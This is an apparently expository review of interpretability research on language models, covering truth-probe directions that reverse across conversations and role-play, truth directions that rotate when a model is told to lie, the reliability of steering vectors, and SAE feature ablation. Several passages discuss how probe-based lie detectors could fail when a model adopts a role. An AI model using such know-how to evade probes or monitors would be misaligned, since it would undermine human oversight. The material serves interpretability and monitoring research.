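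Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found directions that reverse completely. Most of their experiments used Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and gave the model each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the activation at the answer and trained a linear classifier to distinguish factual from non-factual answers.

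Some questions were generic, covering basic science and facts about the model, such as whether it is a language model. Others were specific to the conversation being studied, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

To summarise the results, they calculated a *margin*:

margin = the sum, over questions, of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

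If the classifier gives the factual answer a score of 3 and the non-factual answer −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores are swapped, it subtracts 5. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the margin, so a negative margin means that the classifier scores the non-factual answers higher overall.

The first test used a short prompt in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. After the announcement, the classifier separated factual and non-factual answers much less clearly. After two examples of inverted answers, it ranked non-factual answers above factual ones. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

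Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that this reversal could have the same cause as the one in Othello. In ordinary conversations, the factual answer is also the one the model is expected to give, so the classifier may have learned to detect the expected answer. On opposite day the expected answer is the false one, so a direction for "expected" would look like a reversed direction for "factual".

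To rule this out, the researchers retrained the classifier on generic questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so it could succeed only by finding a direction that identified factual answers in both cases. They then tested it throughout two longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Other models had produced both conversations, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma as if it had taken part.

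The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about consciousness or chakras became negative, so the retraining had not prevented the reversal. The effect was similar when Gemma generated its own replies in the consciousness conversation and when the researchers used the original classifier.

The model's own answers changed in much the same way. This table gives the share that were factually correct:

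| Questions | No earlier context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The table shows that the model answered almost all the generic questions correctly to begin with but was less reliable on consciousness and chakras. This may be another reason why the generic questions remained stable. The conversations may have changed facts on which the model was less reliable, not just facts relevant to the topic. Testing this would require a conversation that argues against something the model very reliably gets right.

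The "correct" answers about consciousness are also open to dispute. The chakras conversation is better evidence in this respect, because its claims are more clearly false.

### What makes the flip stronger or weaker

Several further tests by Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the subject of the text. In one, two copies of a language model argued about whether they are conscious. The margin for the consciousness questions moved back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

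Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. After the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its readings barely changed. They changed more after a story about a conscious language model also called Gemma. Mentioning a false claim is therefore not enough to produce the full effect, which seems to depend on whether the model has apparently supported the claim in its own voice.

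The researchers added one more exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, consisting of a request to review the earlier answers and a reply that criticised them. The margin for questions about chakras moved partway back towards the correct order. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, even though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. This suggests that the classifier isn't simply detecting the answer the model would give.

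The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, while the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. The smaller model may be worse at using context in general, so this doesn't show that size itself is the cause. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B also showed the opposite-day reversal. However, it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly without any context, so the researchers could not use it to study the longer conversations.

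A steering experiment used a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer, where it predicted whether the correct answer was "yes". With no earlier context, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the effect reversed, making the model more likely to answer "no". For questions about consciousness, the direction had similar effects with and without the conversation.

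The steering experiment can't show whether the original factuality direction causes the model's answers, because the two directions come from different positions in the text. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that they studied only a few conversations and concepts, that asking the test question could change the model's role, and that they don't know what mechanism produces the reversals.

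### Whether the direction or its content changed

If the margin is negative after the chakras conversation, the direction may still mean "true", with the model now representing false claims about chakras as true, or the direction may have come to mean something else. Similarly, if a thermometer reads 30°C in a room where it used to read 20°C, either the room is warmer or the thermometer is faulty, and putting the thermometer in ice water would help show which.

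If the direction had reversed its meaning for everything, the generic questions should have reversed too. They did on opposite day but not in the longer conversations, which favours the view that the content changed. But this check covers only generic facts, so the direction could have kept its meaning for basic science and changed it for chakras, as the local view allows.

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play account, in which the model's representations follow the part it is playing rather than a deeper belief, so the direction might mean something like "true according to the current speaker". This fits most of their results. The speaker in the chakras conversation sincerely endorses the claims, while the author of a science-fiction story does not, and two speakers in an argument endorse opposite claims. On opposite day, the speaker openly gives false answers without believing them,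 so a classifier could learn to separate the speaker's view from the answer the game requires.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this more directly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin and more general figures from different periods. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether", and matched them with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. If a truth direction followed the speaker's beliefs, only the statements the character would have believed should have moved to the true side.

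The character prompts worked well on the model's behaviour, and the model identified itself as the character every time, but its truth readings changed little. For all 15 characters, the prompts raised the scores of statements the character believed relative to their matched controls, as predicted, but by much too little to move them to the true side. Even fine-tuning the model on examples of a character moved the believed statements only about 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one.

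The fine-tuned models also gave up these beliefs easily. When the researchers had a model assert one and then told it that many experts disagreed, it defended the belief only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims.

These results count against "true according to the current speaker" as a general description, but the two studies used different models, topics and contexts. A prompt that introduces Darwin may have less effect than a long conversation in which the model repeatedly endorses a claim. Sturgeon and colleagues also mostly read each statement as part of the user's message, where it isn't necessarily the character's own claim. This probably matters little, because the results were similar when they placed the statements in the model's reply.

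### Rotation without a rotating direction

Lampinen and colleagues applied the same classifier before and after a conversation. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, instead estimated a separate direction for each of two conditions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge statements as true or false, instructing it to be honest in one condition and to lie in the other. For each condition, they subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones at each layer.

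In the early layers, the honest and lying directions were nearly parallel. They began to separate at about layer 9, became perpendicular in the middle layers and nearly opposite in the later ones. The same thing happened when the researchers told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. It also happened for left and right when the model had to describe an object's position from another person's point of view, so the effect isn't specific to truth.

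Yang and colleagues describe this as a rotation of the truth direction. But fixed directions could produce the same result. Let h be +1 when the model is honest and −1 when it lies. The model's answer is then "True" when τ·h is +1 and "False" when it is −1. Suppose one fixed vector u represents the truth of the statement and another, v, represents the answer the model will give:

activation = τ·u + τ·h·v.

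This is the formula for negation with honesty in place of polarity. The direction from false to true is u + v when the model is honest and u − v when it lies. If u and v are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between these two directions is

(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²) / (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²).

If v is absent in the early layers, the similarity is 1. It falls to 0 when u and v are equally long, and to −0.8 when ‖v‖² is nine times ‖u‖². The measured directions appear to rotate even though u and v change only in length.

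The task also gives reason to expect a reversal near the end of the network, at least if the activations come from the end of the prompt, because the last layer has to favour the word the model is about to produce. For a true statement, that word is "True" when the model is honest and "False" when it lies. Yang and colleagues excluded cases where the model did not follow the instruction, so in their data the answer always matched τ·h.

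Failed lies, in which the model was told to lie but gave the honest answer, partly test this explanation. If the later layers represented only the answer, failed lies should look like honest answers along the true–false direction. In a separate analysis, Yang and colleagues found that failed lies matched neither honest answers nor successful lies. The explanation with two fixed vectors is therefore incomplete, though it may still account for most of the apparent rotation.

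Yang and colleagues also looked for parts of the model that cause the change. They recorded the outputs of a few middle-layer attention heads while the model was lying and inserted them while it was being honest. This moved the model's answers towards lying and produced much of the same rotation, while inserting the outputs of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the rotation and the lying share a cause, not that the rotation itself makes the model lie.

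The conversation results do not show the same progression. In Gemma, the reversal was already present at the first layers where Lampinen and colleagues could reliably read factuality, and it continued through the later layers. They found no earlier stage at which the model clearly had the correct answer about chakras. Such a stage could still exist at an earlier token, because they took their readings after the answer.

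### When a better label explains something

In the Othello, negation and lying examples, a direction gives the correct value of a concept y in some contexts and the opposite value in others. If we define c as +1 in the first kind of context and −1 in the second, the direction gives the correct value of y·c in both. In Othello, c depends on whose turn it is. For negation, it depends on whether "not" is present, and for lying, on whether the model is told to lie.

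A direction that reverses with context can always be given a single label by adding a variable, c, that records which of its two meanings applies in each context. The existence of such a label is therefore no evidence for the global view. If a probe works in some of ten contexts and reverses in the others, there are 1,024 possible patterns, and someone who assigns c after seeing the results can fit any of them. The local view fits equally well, because c can be read as a list of the regions where the direction has each meaning.

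Even when no direction reverses, a representation can be described in more than one way. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this either a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

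A label becomes informative when it predicts cases that weren't used to choose it. If someone states a rule for c in advance and the rule is worthless, it has a 50% chance of being right about each new context and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about ten in a row.

The Othello label easily passes this test. One simple rule, based on whether the move number is odd or even, covers every square on the board and works on 1,000 games not used to train the probes. The rule also predicts what happens when researchers edit the board, which the probes' accuracy alone would not guarantee.

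The negation label does fairly well because the rule predicts which statements will reverse and, together with the lengths of t_G and t_P, at which layers. The rule doesn't guarantee that t_G will keep its meaning in other contexts. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G might itself be a mixture that includes a direction that reverses in French. According to the reply, nobody could rule this out without testing every possible change of context, but t_G had worked well on new topics and realistic lies.

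Double negatives could show which version of the rule is right. "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" contains "not" twice, but the negatives cancel out. The reading along t_P should be negative if p depends on whether the word "not" appears, and positive if t_P represents whether Paris and France go together.

The label for conversations has the weakest support. Training on opposite day exposed the classifier to one kind of context, but the chakras conversation introduced another. Calling this second context a "role" explains the reversal only if roles can be identified without looking at the readings. Sturgeon and colleagues did this by deciding beforehand what each historical character believed. They predicted the direction of the change correctly, but not its size. A stronger test would use long conversations, have people judge in advance which claims the speaker would endorse,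 and include both claims the model initially judges correctly with high confidence and claims it judges with low confidence.

Inventing a new label for every wrong reading would also be a mistake. Levinstein and Herrmann cite a proposal by Harding that an activation pattern represents a property only if it can also *misrepresent* it. A direction for truth should sometimes assign "true" to a false claim, just as a person can believe something false. If researchers redefine the direction after each such case to make the reading correct, they can never find that a model represents something wrongly.

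A label that passes these tests may still be of little use for monitoring if the context that reverses the direction is hard to detect. Someone can read a disc's colour from the "mine" direction by counting the moves, and can correct a probe for negation by looking for the word "not". But if a lie detector reverses when the model adopts a role, and the model does so without any obvious sign in the text, someone using the detector can't tell which way to read it.

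## Whether one steering vector works on every input

Steering directly tests whether adding a direction has the same effect everywhere. If it does, a single vector should push the model towards a behaviour on every input. The vectors that researchers use mostly work on average, but on many inputs they push the model away from the behaviour. These failures could mean that a behaviour has different directions in different regions, though several more ordinary problems would cause similar failures.

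### How to build a steering vector and score it

A common way to compute a steering vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and others introduced. To get a vector for short-sightedness, researchers give the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. They append the letter of the short-sighted answer to each question and record the activation at that letter, then do the same with the other answer. The steering vector is the first activation minus the second, averaged over all the questions. If three questions give differences of (2, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 0), the vector is (2, 0).

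Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, scored such vectors on one input at a time. They took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They measured this gap while adding the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the original vector, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the input's *steerability*. Here is a made-up example with three strengths:

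| Input | Gap at −1 | Gap at 0 | Gap at 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about money | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Question about health | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Average | −0.05 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The vector makes the short-sighted answer more likely on the money question and less likely on the health question. Tan and colleagues call inputs like the health question *anti-steerable*. The average slope is still positive, so the vector would look successful in a study that reported only averages.

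### Inputs pushed the wrong way

Tan and colleagues built steering vectors for 40 datasets in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. The datasets covered traits such as power-seeking, political views and willingness to be corrected. The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and several datasets had almost as many anti-steerable inputs as steerable ones. In some of the worst cases, the slopes formed two separate clusters, one negative.

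The format of the answers explains part of the split into two clusters with opposite effects, which could otherwise suggest that the vector has opposite meanings in two regions. Each question labels its options "A" and "B", and in many datasets the options are just "Yes" and "No". The researchers randomised which label went with the behaviour so that the vector would not simply encode a preference for one letter, but the slopes often still depended on the label. Some datasets were easier to steer when the answer showing the behaviour was "A", and others when it was "B".

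Suppose adding a vector raises the short-sighted answer over the other by 0.4 and, separately, raises "A" over "B" by 0.9. The slope is then 1.3 when the short-sighted answer is "A" and −0.5 when it is "B". Because the labels are random, about half the inputs are anti-steerable. Yet the vector has the same two effects on every input, and the apparent reversal comes from scoring it only for short-sightedness. The Othello probes seemed to reverse for a similar reason.

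Answer format explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Tan and colleagues suspect there are more biases of this kind. They also found that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.77), so the failures are not mainly due to quirks in how one model was trained.

Successfully steering inputs similar to the training data is evidence only of local linearity, since any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. To test whether steering vectors also work further from that data, one study changed the prompt, for example by telling the model that humans were or were not watching it. Datasets that were easy to steer under the usual prompt mostly stayed easy (the correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). This favours a direction whose effect extends beyond its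 original setting, although steering was somewhat weaker on average under the new prompts.

The researchers also built new vectors under the changed prompts. The more a prompt changed the model's unsteered answers, the less the new vector resembled the old one (rank correlation −0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen). So the measured direction of change seems to shift with context, even where the old vector still works reasonably well.

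### What predicts success

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied whether the activations used to build steering vectors explain why the vectors are unreliable. They tested Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors worked better when the difference between the activations for the two answers pointed in a similar direction across examples, and when those activations were well separated along the steering vector.

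The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes both measures in detail. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. Separation is the distance between the two classes' averages along the vector, divided by the typical spread within a class. If the averages are 2 units apart and the spread is 0.5, the separation is 4 and the classes barely overlap. If the spread is 2 instead, the separation is 1, and a probe along the vector would have an AUROC of only about 0.76.

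Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but neither measure establishes it. Agreement would also be low if there were one global direction and each question added its own irrelevant content, such as the wording of its two answers. Overlap along the steering vector doesn't rule out a global direction from which the behaviour can be read, either. The thesis illustrates a case where two classes overlap along the line between their averages, but a linear classifier separates them fairly well along a different direction.

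These results rule out the explanation that researchers had too few questions. Vectors for the same behaviour varied a great deal when trained on 5 to 30 examples, but repeated samples of 200 to 500 gave vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Samples that large from a dataset of 1,000 questions must overlap, which raises the figure a little. More importantly, resampling detects only random errors, so it would miss a vector's bias towards the letter "A", which would appear in every sample.

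Braun and colleagues also built vectors from seven types of prompt, with and without instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they steered about equally well. A low cosine similarity between vectors from two regions is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that each region needs its own vector.

### Disagreement that follows the question

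To find out why the differences disagree, researchers need several differences for the same question. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected these for 20 concepts, such as apathy or a habit of talking about food, in three Gemma and Llama models. ("Rank-1" means steering with a single vector.) For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. The researchers applied each pair to every question, which gave 500 differences per layer.

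They then calculated the average cosine similarity among differences for the same question and divided it by the average among all the differences. They call this ratio *granularity*. Three made-up concepts show what it picks out:

| Concept | Similarity within a question | Similarity overall | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady direction | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| Inconsistent instructions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
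| Direction that follows the question | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4.0 |

The last two concepts have the same low overall agreement, so they would be hard to distinguish with the measure in Braun's studies. Only the last concept has a direction that varies systematically from question to question, as the local view predicts.

Concepts with higher granularity had lower scores at their best setting (a correlation of −0.46), with granularity accounting for about a fifth of the variation in those scores. They also took more attempts to tune, with a correlation of 0.37 or 0.44 depending on the analysis. The figures seem to pool the three models, in which case each of the 20 concepts appears three times. The researchers calculated granularity just before the model began its answer, but built their steering vectors from activations during the answer.

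Repairing the vector by grouping inconsistent instructions or giving every difference equal weight also helped mainly when granularity was low. Concepts with high granularity stayed about as hard to steer, which suggests that the difficulty does not come from a badly estimated average.

Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single vector often exists, and that many reported failures come from using it at the wrong layer or strength. The best layer varied a lot between concepts, but many earlier studies had used the same layer for all of them. The layers where the differences agreed most were usually good places to steer. When the researchers searched only the 15 layers with the most agreement, they needed an average of 8.2 attempts to get within 5% of the best score they found, down from 13.7. Final scores hardly changed on average, but they were noticeably worse for 8 of the 60 combinations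 of model and concept.

This is good evidence that a bad setting can make a usable vector look useless, but weaker evidence that the vector works on every input. Each setting received one overall score for how strongly the answers expressed the concept and how coherent they were, so a vector could score well and still fail on a substantial minority of questions, as in the table of slopes above.

Tuning alone is also unlikely to explain the results of Tan and colleagues. They repeated the search over layers for their worst datasets, and the best layer was nearly always the one they had already chosen. Wider and narrower ranges of steering strength gave similar results. However, these checks used each dataset's average, so they don't show whether different inputs would do best at different layers.

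### Choosing a vector by region

If a concept has different directions in different regions, choosing a steering vector by region should work better than using the same one everywhere. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on attention heads in *IDEEA*. For each head, they split the activations from truthful answers into two to six clusters and did the same for untruthful answers. They then paired each untruthful cluster with a truthful one and took the direction from one centre to the other.

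The most direct test of the regional view is the version of IDEEA that finds the cluster nearest to the current activation and adds that cluster's direction. A second version adds the direction best aligned with the current activation, to disturb the activation less.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score combines truthfulness with informativeness, because a model could otherwise do well by refusing to answer. These are averages over six models:

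| Method | What it applies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Nothing | 0.60 |
| CAA | One vector at one layer | 0.66 |
| ITI | One vector for each chosen head | 0.66 |
| SEA | The same projections for every input | 0.71 |
| IDEEA, nearest cluster | A direction chosen by region | 0.73 |
| IDEEA, least disturbance | A direction chosen by alignment | 0.75 |

ITI (inference-time intervention) is the closest comparison because it also steers individual heads and differs mainly in using a fixed vector. Wang and colleagues report that the least-disturbance version improved on the unsteered models by 34.2% on average, compared with 16.2% for ITI. About half of the 34.2% comes from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from a low starting point. ITI was slightly ahead on two of the six models. SEA was clearly ahead of IDEEA on two models, although it applies the same operation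 to every input. That operation is more flexible than adding a fixed vector, because a projection changes each activation by a different amount.

The advantage was less consistent on other tasks, which the researchers tried only on Llama 3 8B:

- **Political opinions:** When the aim was to turn left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones, the nearest-cluster version succeeded 46.2% of the time and CAA 45.6%. The least-disturbance version reached 50.6%, but with a wide margin of error.
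- **Harmful requests:** The nearest-cluster version made 84.7% of responses safe, compared with 79.1% for ITI. Adding a single SAE feature did better than either, at 91.7%.
- **Dividing money:** In a game where the model splits money with a partner, the nearest-cluster version was a little ahead of ITI on average and the least-disturbance version a little behind.

Some of this gain could come from flexibility alone. IDEEA has several directions per head, while ITI has one. The researchers could also tune IDEEA's number of clusters, so they tried 45 combinations of settings for IDEEA and 9 for ITI. They chose the settings for TruthfulQA on one part of the questions and scored them on another, which prevents the simplest kind of overfitting. But this doesn't show that the regions matter, because a larger set of interventions may contain a better one for some other reason.

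The most informative control would keep IDEEA's directions but assign them to inputs at random. If scores fell to ITI's level, the gain would come from matching directions to regions. Wang and colleagues do not include this control among their main comparisons, but they did test a less restricted variant, in which each input could combine its nearest truthful cluster with its nearest untruthful one, even if the two had not been paired. This variant did worse than the nearest-cluster version on all six models, by 0.033 on average.

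That result counts against the idea that more flexibility always helps, but it doesn't clearly favour regional directions. The standard method pairs the clusters so that the resulting directions are as similar as possible. The method therefore works best when its local directions stay close to a common direction, which suggests they are mostly adjustments to it.

The researchers believe clustering helps because truthful answers form several groups, and a single vector can push the model into the group of refusals. On Llama 2 7B, ITI did raise the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, while the least-disturbance version cut it to 15%. But CAA cut it to 17% with one fixed vector, so avoiding refusals doesn't require regional directions.

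### A more flexible method

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains small changes to the weights of the attention heads in every layer instead of using a fixed steering vector. The training data are pairs of preferred and rejected responses. These changes stay fixed after training, but their effect on the activations depends on the text. The user names the desired concept in the prompt, and the same trained weights can steer toward concepts that were not in the training data.

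On AxBench, a steering benchmark, MetaSteer scored between 1.51 and 1.62 out of 2 on six models, while ordinary prompting scored between 0.97 and 1.53. MetaSteer also beat the best reference method on all six models at making them answer in a particular language, and roughly tied with it on personality traits. These comparisons are with strong task-specific methods, mostly prompts, so they don't measure the gain over a fixed vector.

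MetaSteer's extra flexibility could easily explain its gains over CAA. MetaSteer adjusts more than a hundred weight matrices and learns from at least tens of thousands of examples, while CAA adds a single averaged vector. MetaSteer also has the concept's name in the prompt. To test whether meanings are local to a region, a comparison would need to give a fixed vector the same prompt and training data.

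For 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the CAA vector and the average shift that MetaSteer causes. The similarity was highest for broad changes, such as the language or format of a response, and lower for ways of framing an argument. This comparison can't show whether MetaSteer's shift varies between inputs, because it averages over them. A low similarity shows that MetaSteer's average direction differs from CAA's, but the shift could still be the same on every input.

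### Fixed directions with varying effects

A steering vector's effect can vary between inputs even if every concept has one fixed direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes such directions but allows them to overlap, as they must if there are more concepts than dimensions.

In one account of steering, each input has an imaginary cylinder whose axis runs from the current activation to the activation for a fluent response that expresses the target concept. Only the concept directions are shared between inputs. The axis differs, so a steering vector averaged over many inputs won't lie exactly along it. The part of the vector along the axis moves the model towards the target, while the part at right angles affects a mixture of concepts and may help or hinder the target concept, depending on its angle around the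 axis.

The steering angle that helps is hard to predict because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same activation vector. Suppose formality has the direction (1, 0), politeness (0, 1) and legal language (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector (3, 4) could then be 3 units of formality plus 4 of politeness, or 5 units of legal language. Two inputs could share this vector and still respond differently to steering at an angle to it.

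Gao and colleagues tested the account on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. They compared each steering vector with the input's own axis and gradually removed the part perpendicular to that axis. As they removed more of it, steering had to be stronger for the concept to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. The perpendicular part therefore has real effects and is not just estimation noise.

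They also compared pairs of inputs to see whether those with similar local directions responded similarly to steering. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. On a simple regional account it should be positive, because inputs with the same local direction should respond alike to the same vector. But the researchers measured the response by the steering strength at which the concept first appeared in generated text, and if that measurement is noisy, that would also weaken any correlation.

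Fixed directions alone cannot produce varying effects, however much they overlap. In the cylindrical account, later layers must also respond differently to the same added vector depending on the rest of the activation, as in the earlier argument about J(x)v. The account is best read as a more detailed version of that argument, and it doesn't require a concept's direction to change between regions.

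### Four causes of failure

A steering vector can fail on an input for at least four reasons, which three kinds of experiment can tell apart:

| Cause | Experiment | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly estimated vector | Rebuild the vector from separate samples, and change the answer format | The samples disagree, or the effect follows the format |
| Wrong layer or strength | Vary both and score every input | One setting works on nearly all inputs |
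| Later layers respond differently | Build a vector in each region and test each in every region | The vectors agree, but all of them fail in the same regions |
| Different directions in different regions | The same exchange of vectors | Each region's own vector works best there |

Random sampling error, which is part of the first cause, is unlikely to explain most of the failures in those datasets, because samples of a few hundred questions agree almost perfectly. Contamination by the answer format does cause failures in some of those datasets, and researchers can check for it by swapping the labels on the same question.

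Steering strength explains weak steering better than it explains reversed steering. If an input's slope is negative even at low strengths, steering harder in the same direction is unlikely to fix it. If the slope is positive at first and the answers then get worse, the steering is probably too strong. Fitting one line across the whole range can hide this difference, so researchers should also look at the slope near zero.

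The last two causes are the hardest to separate, because in both a vector works in one region and fails in another. Researchers can tell them apart by testing each region's vector in the other region. Suppose they build one vector from questions about work and another from questions about family, scale them to the same length, and test both on new questions of each kind. If the work vector has a slope of 1.2 on work questions and 0.1 on family questions, while the family vector has a slope of 0.2 on work and 1.1 on family, each topic has its own effective direction. If both vectors have slopes of about 1.2 on work and 0.1 on family, and they point in nearly the same direction, the later layers probably respond less to that direction on family questions.

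A test of whether one steering vector works on every input needs enough data in each region to compute a stable vector, and a control that divides the questions at random. It should also use regions defined in advance. The truth-steering result for Llama 8B, in which directions specific to one dataset slightly outperformed a general one, is only a partial test because the researchers scored every direction on factual questions alone.

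The same approach could help explain why one "yes" direction had opposite effects before and after the conversation about chakras. Researchers could use the same questions and answers to build a new vector after the conversation. If the new vector pointed the opposite way from the old one and pushed answers towards "yes", then the direction that produces "yes" would have reversed. If it pointed the same way as the old one and still pushed answers towards "no", then the later layers would be responding differently to the same direction.

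## Removing one SAE feature in many contexts

An SAE gives each feature one fixed vector, so removing a feature always moves the activation along the same line. If the effect on the output still varies between contexts, the variation must come from how later layers respond. Steering studies can't isolate this response as easily because their vectors are averages that may fit some inputs badly.

### How the removal test works

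*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports a test of this kind on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers took activations from layer 12 of the model's 26 layers and used three types of SAE (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK), which have different ways of keeping most features inactive. Each SAE has about 65,000 features. For every context they sampled in which a feature was active, they followed four steps:

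1. Replace the activation with the SAE's approximation of it, which is a weighted sum of feature vectors.
2. Run the rest of the model and record the score (logit) of every possible next token.
3. Set the feature's weight in the sum to zero and run the rest of the model again.
4. Subtract the first set of scores from the second.

Both runs contain the SAE's approximation error, so they differ only in the missing feature.

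By the earlier first-order formula, removing a feature with vector d and weight z changes the scores by roughly −zJ(x)d. An active feature's weight is positive, so it affects only the length of this change, and the direction depends on J(x)d.

### Telling one direction from several

Suppose there are only three output tokens, and removing a feature changes their scores by (3, 0, 0) in one context and (6, 0, 0) in another. The researchers scale every change to length 1, which turns both into (1, 0, 0), and then average the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts. Here are four made-up features in four contexts each, after scaling:

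| Changes in the four contexts | Average cosine | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.87 | One direction |
| (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) | −0.33 | One axis, two signs |
| (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) | 0.33 | Two directions |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) | −0.33 | A plane |

The second and fourth features have the same average, although one always acts along a single line and the other doesn't. The researchers therefore run several tests in a fixed order and label each feature by the first one it passes:

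- **One direction:** the average cosine is at least 0.80.
- **One axis, two signs:** a single line accounts for at least 80% of the changes, with at least 15% of the contexts on each side.
- **Several directions:** the contexts fall into two to four groups, each with an average cosine of at least 0.70.
- **Low-dimensional subspace:** two, three, four or eight dimensions account for at least 90% of the changes.
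- **Low-dimensional variation:** after subtracting the average direction, two to four dimensions account for at least 80% of what is left.

These are the main thresholds, and most tests have further conditions. Features that fail all the tests can still get a looser label, such as "diffuse" for changes that spread over many dimensions. If no label fits, the feature's geometry is "undefined".

### Facts and operations

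The researchers expected the results to depend on what a feature does, and they borrowed two terms from programming. A *value-like* feature is tied to a piece of information, such as Paris, that stays the same from prompt to prompt. A *pointer-like* feature is tied to an operation, such as copying, that acts on whatever the prompt supplies.

To find value-like features, they used the RAVEL facts about cities. They searched for the smallest set of features that, when swapped between two cities, changed the country the model names but not the other facts it gives.

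For pointer-like features, they used four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt:

- copying the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt
- finding the label that goes with certain words
- applying rules about made-up categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin"
- translating a word after a few examples, which also requires stored knowledge

They selected features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and consistently so across different prompts.

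Most of these sets of pointer-like features clearly affect the model's accuracy. In the labelling task, removing nine TopK features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine control features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The effect was smallest in the copying task with the ReLU SAE, where accuracy fell only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

### Almost no single directions

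A feature needed at least eight usable contexts, which ruled out 8,750 of the 19,382 value-like features. These are the results for the rest:

| Features | Tested | One direction | Low-dimensional | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
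| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

A feature appears among the 239 pointer-like cases once for each task in which it was selected. The table leaves out 26 value-like features, of which 14 had one axis with two signs and 12 had several directions.

Removing a feature changed the output in a single direction across contexts for only 0.2% of value-like features and 1.3% of pointer-like ones. Clean reversals along one line were just as rare, so the effects mostly pointed in many different directions. These results are strong evidence against the idea that an SAE feature changes the whole output in one fixed way, at least at this layer of this model.

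The two types differ more in low-dimensional structure, which the researchers found in 19% of value-like features and 1% of pointer-like ones. Part of that gap may come from the number of contexts per feature. Eight vectors always fit in eight dimensions, so a feature with eight contexts could pass the subspace test even if all its changes were perpendicular to each other. Pointer-like features are active in nearly every example of their task, so they should usually have many more contexts, up to the maximum of 64.

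### How strict the test is

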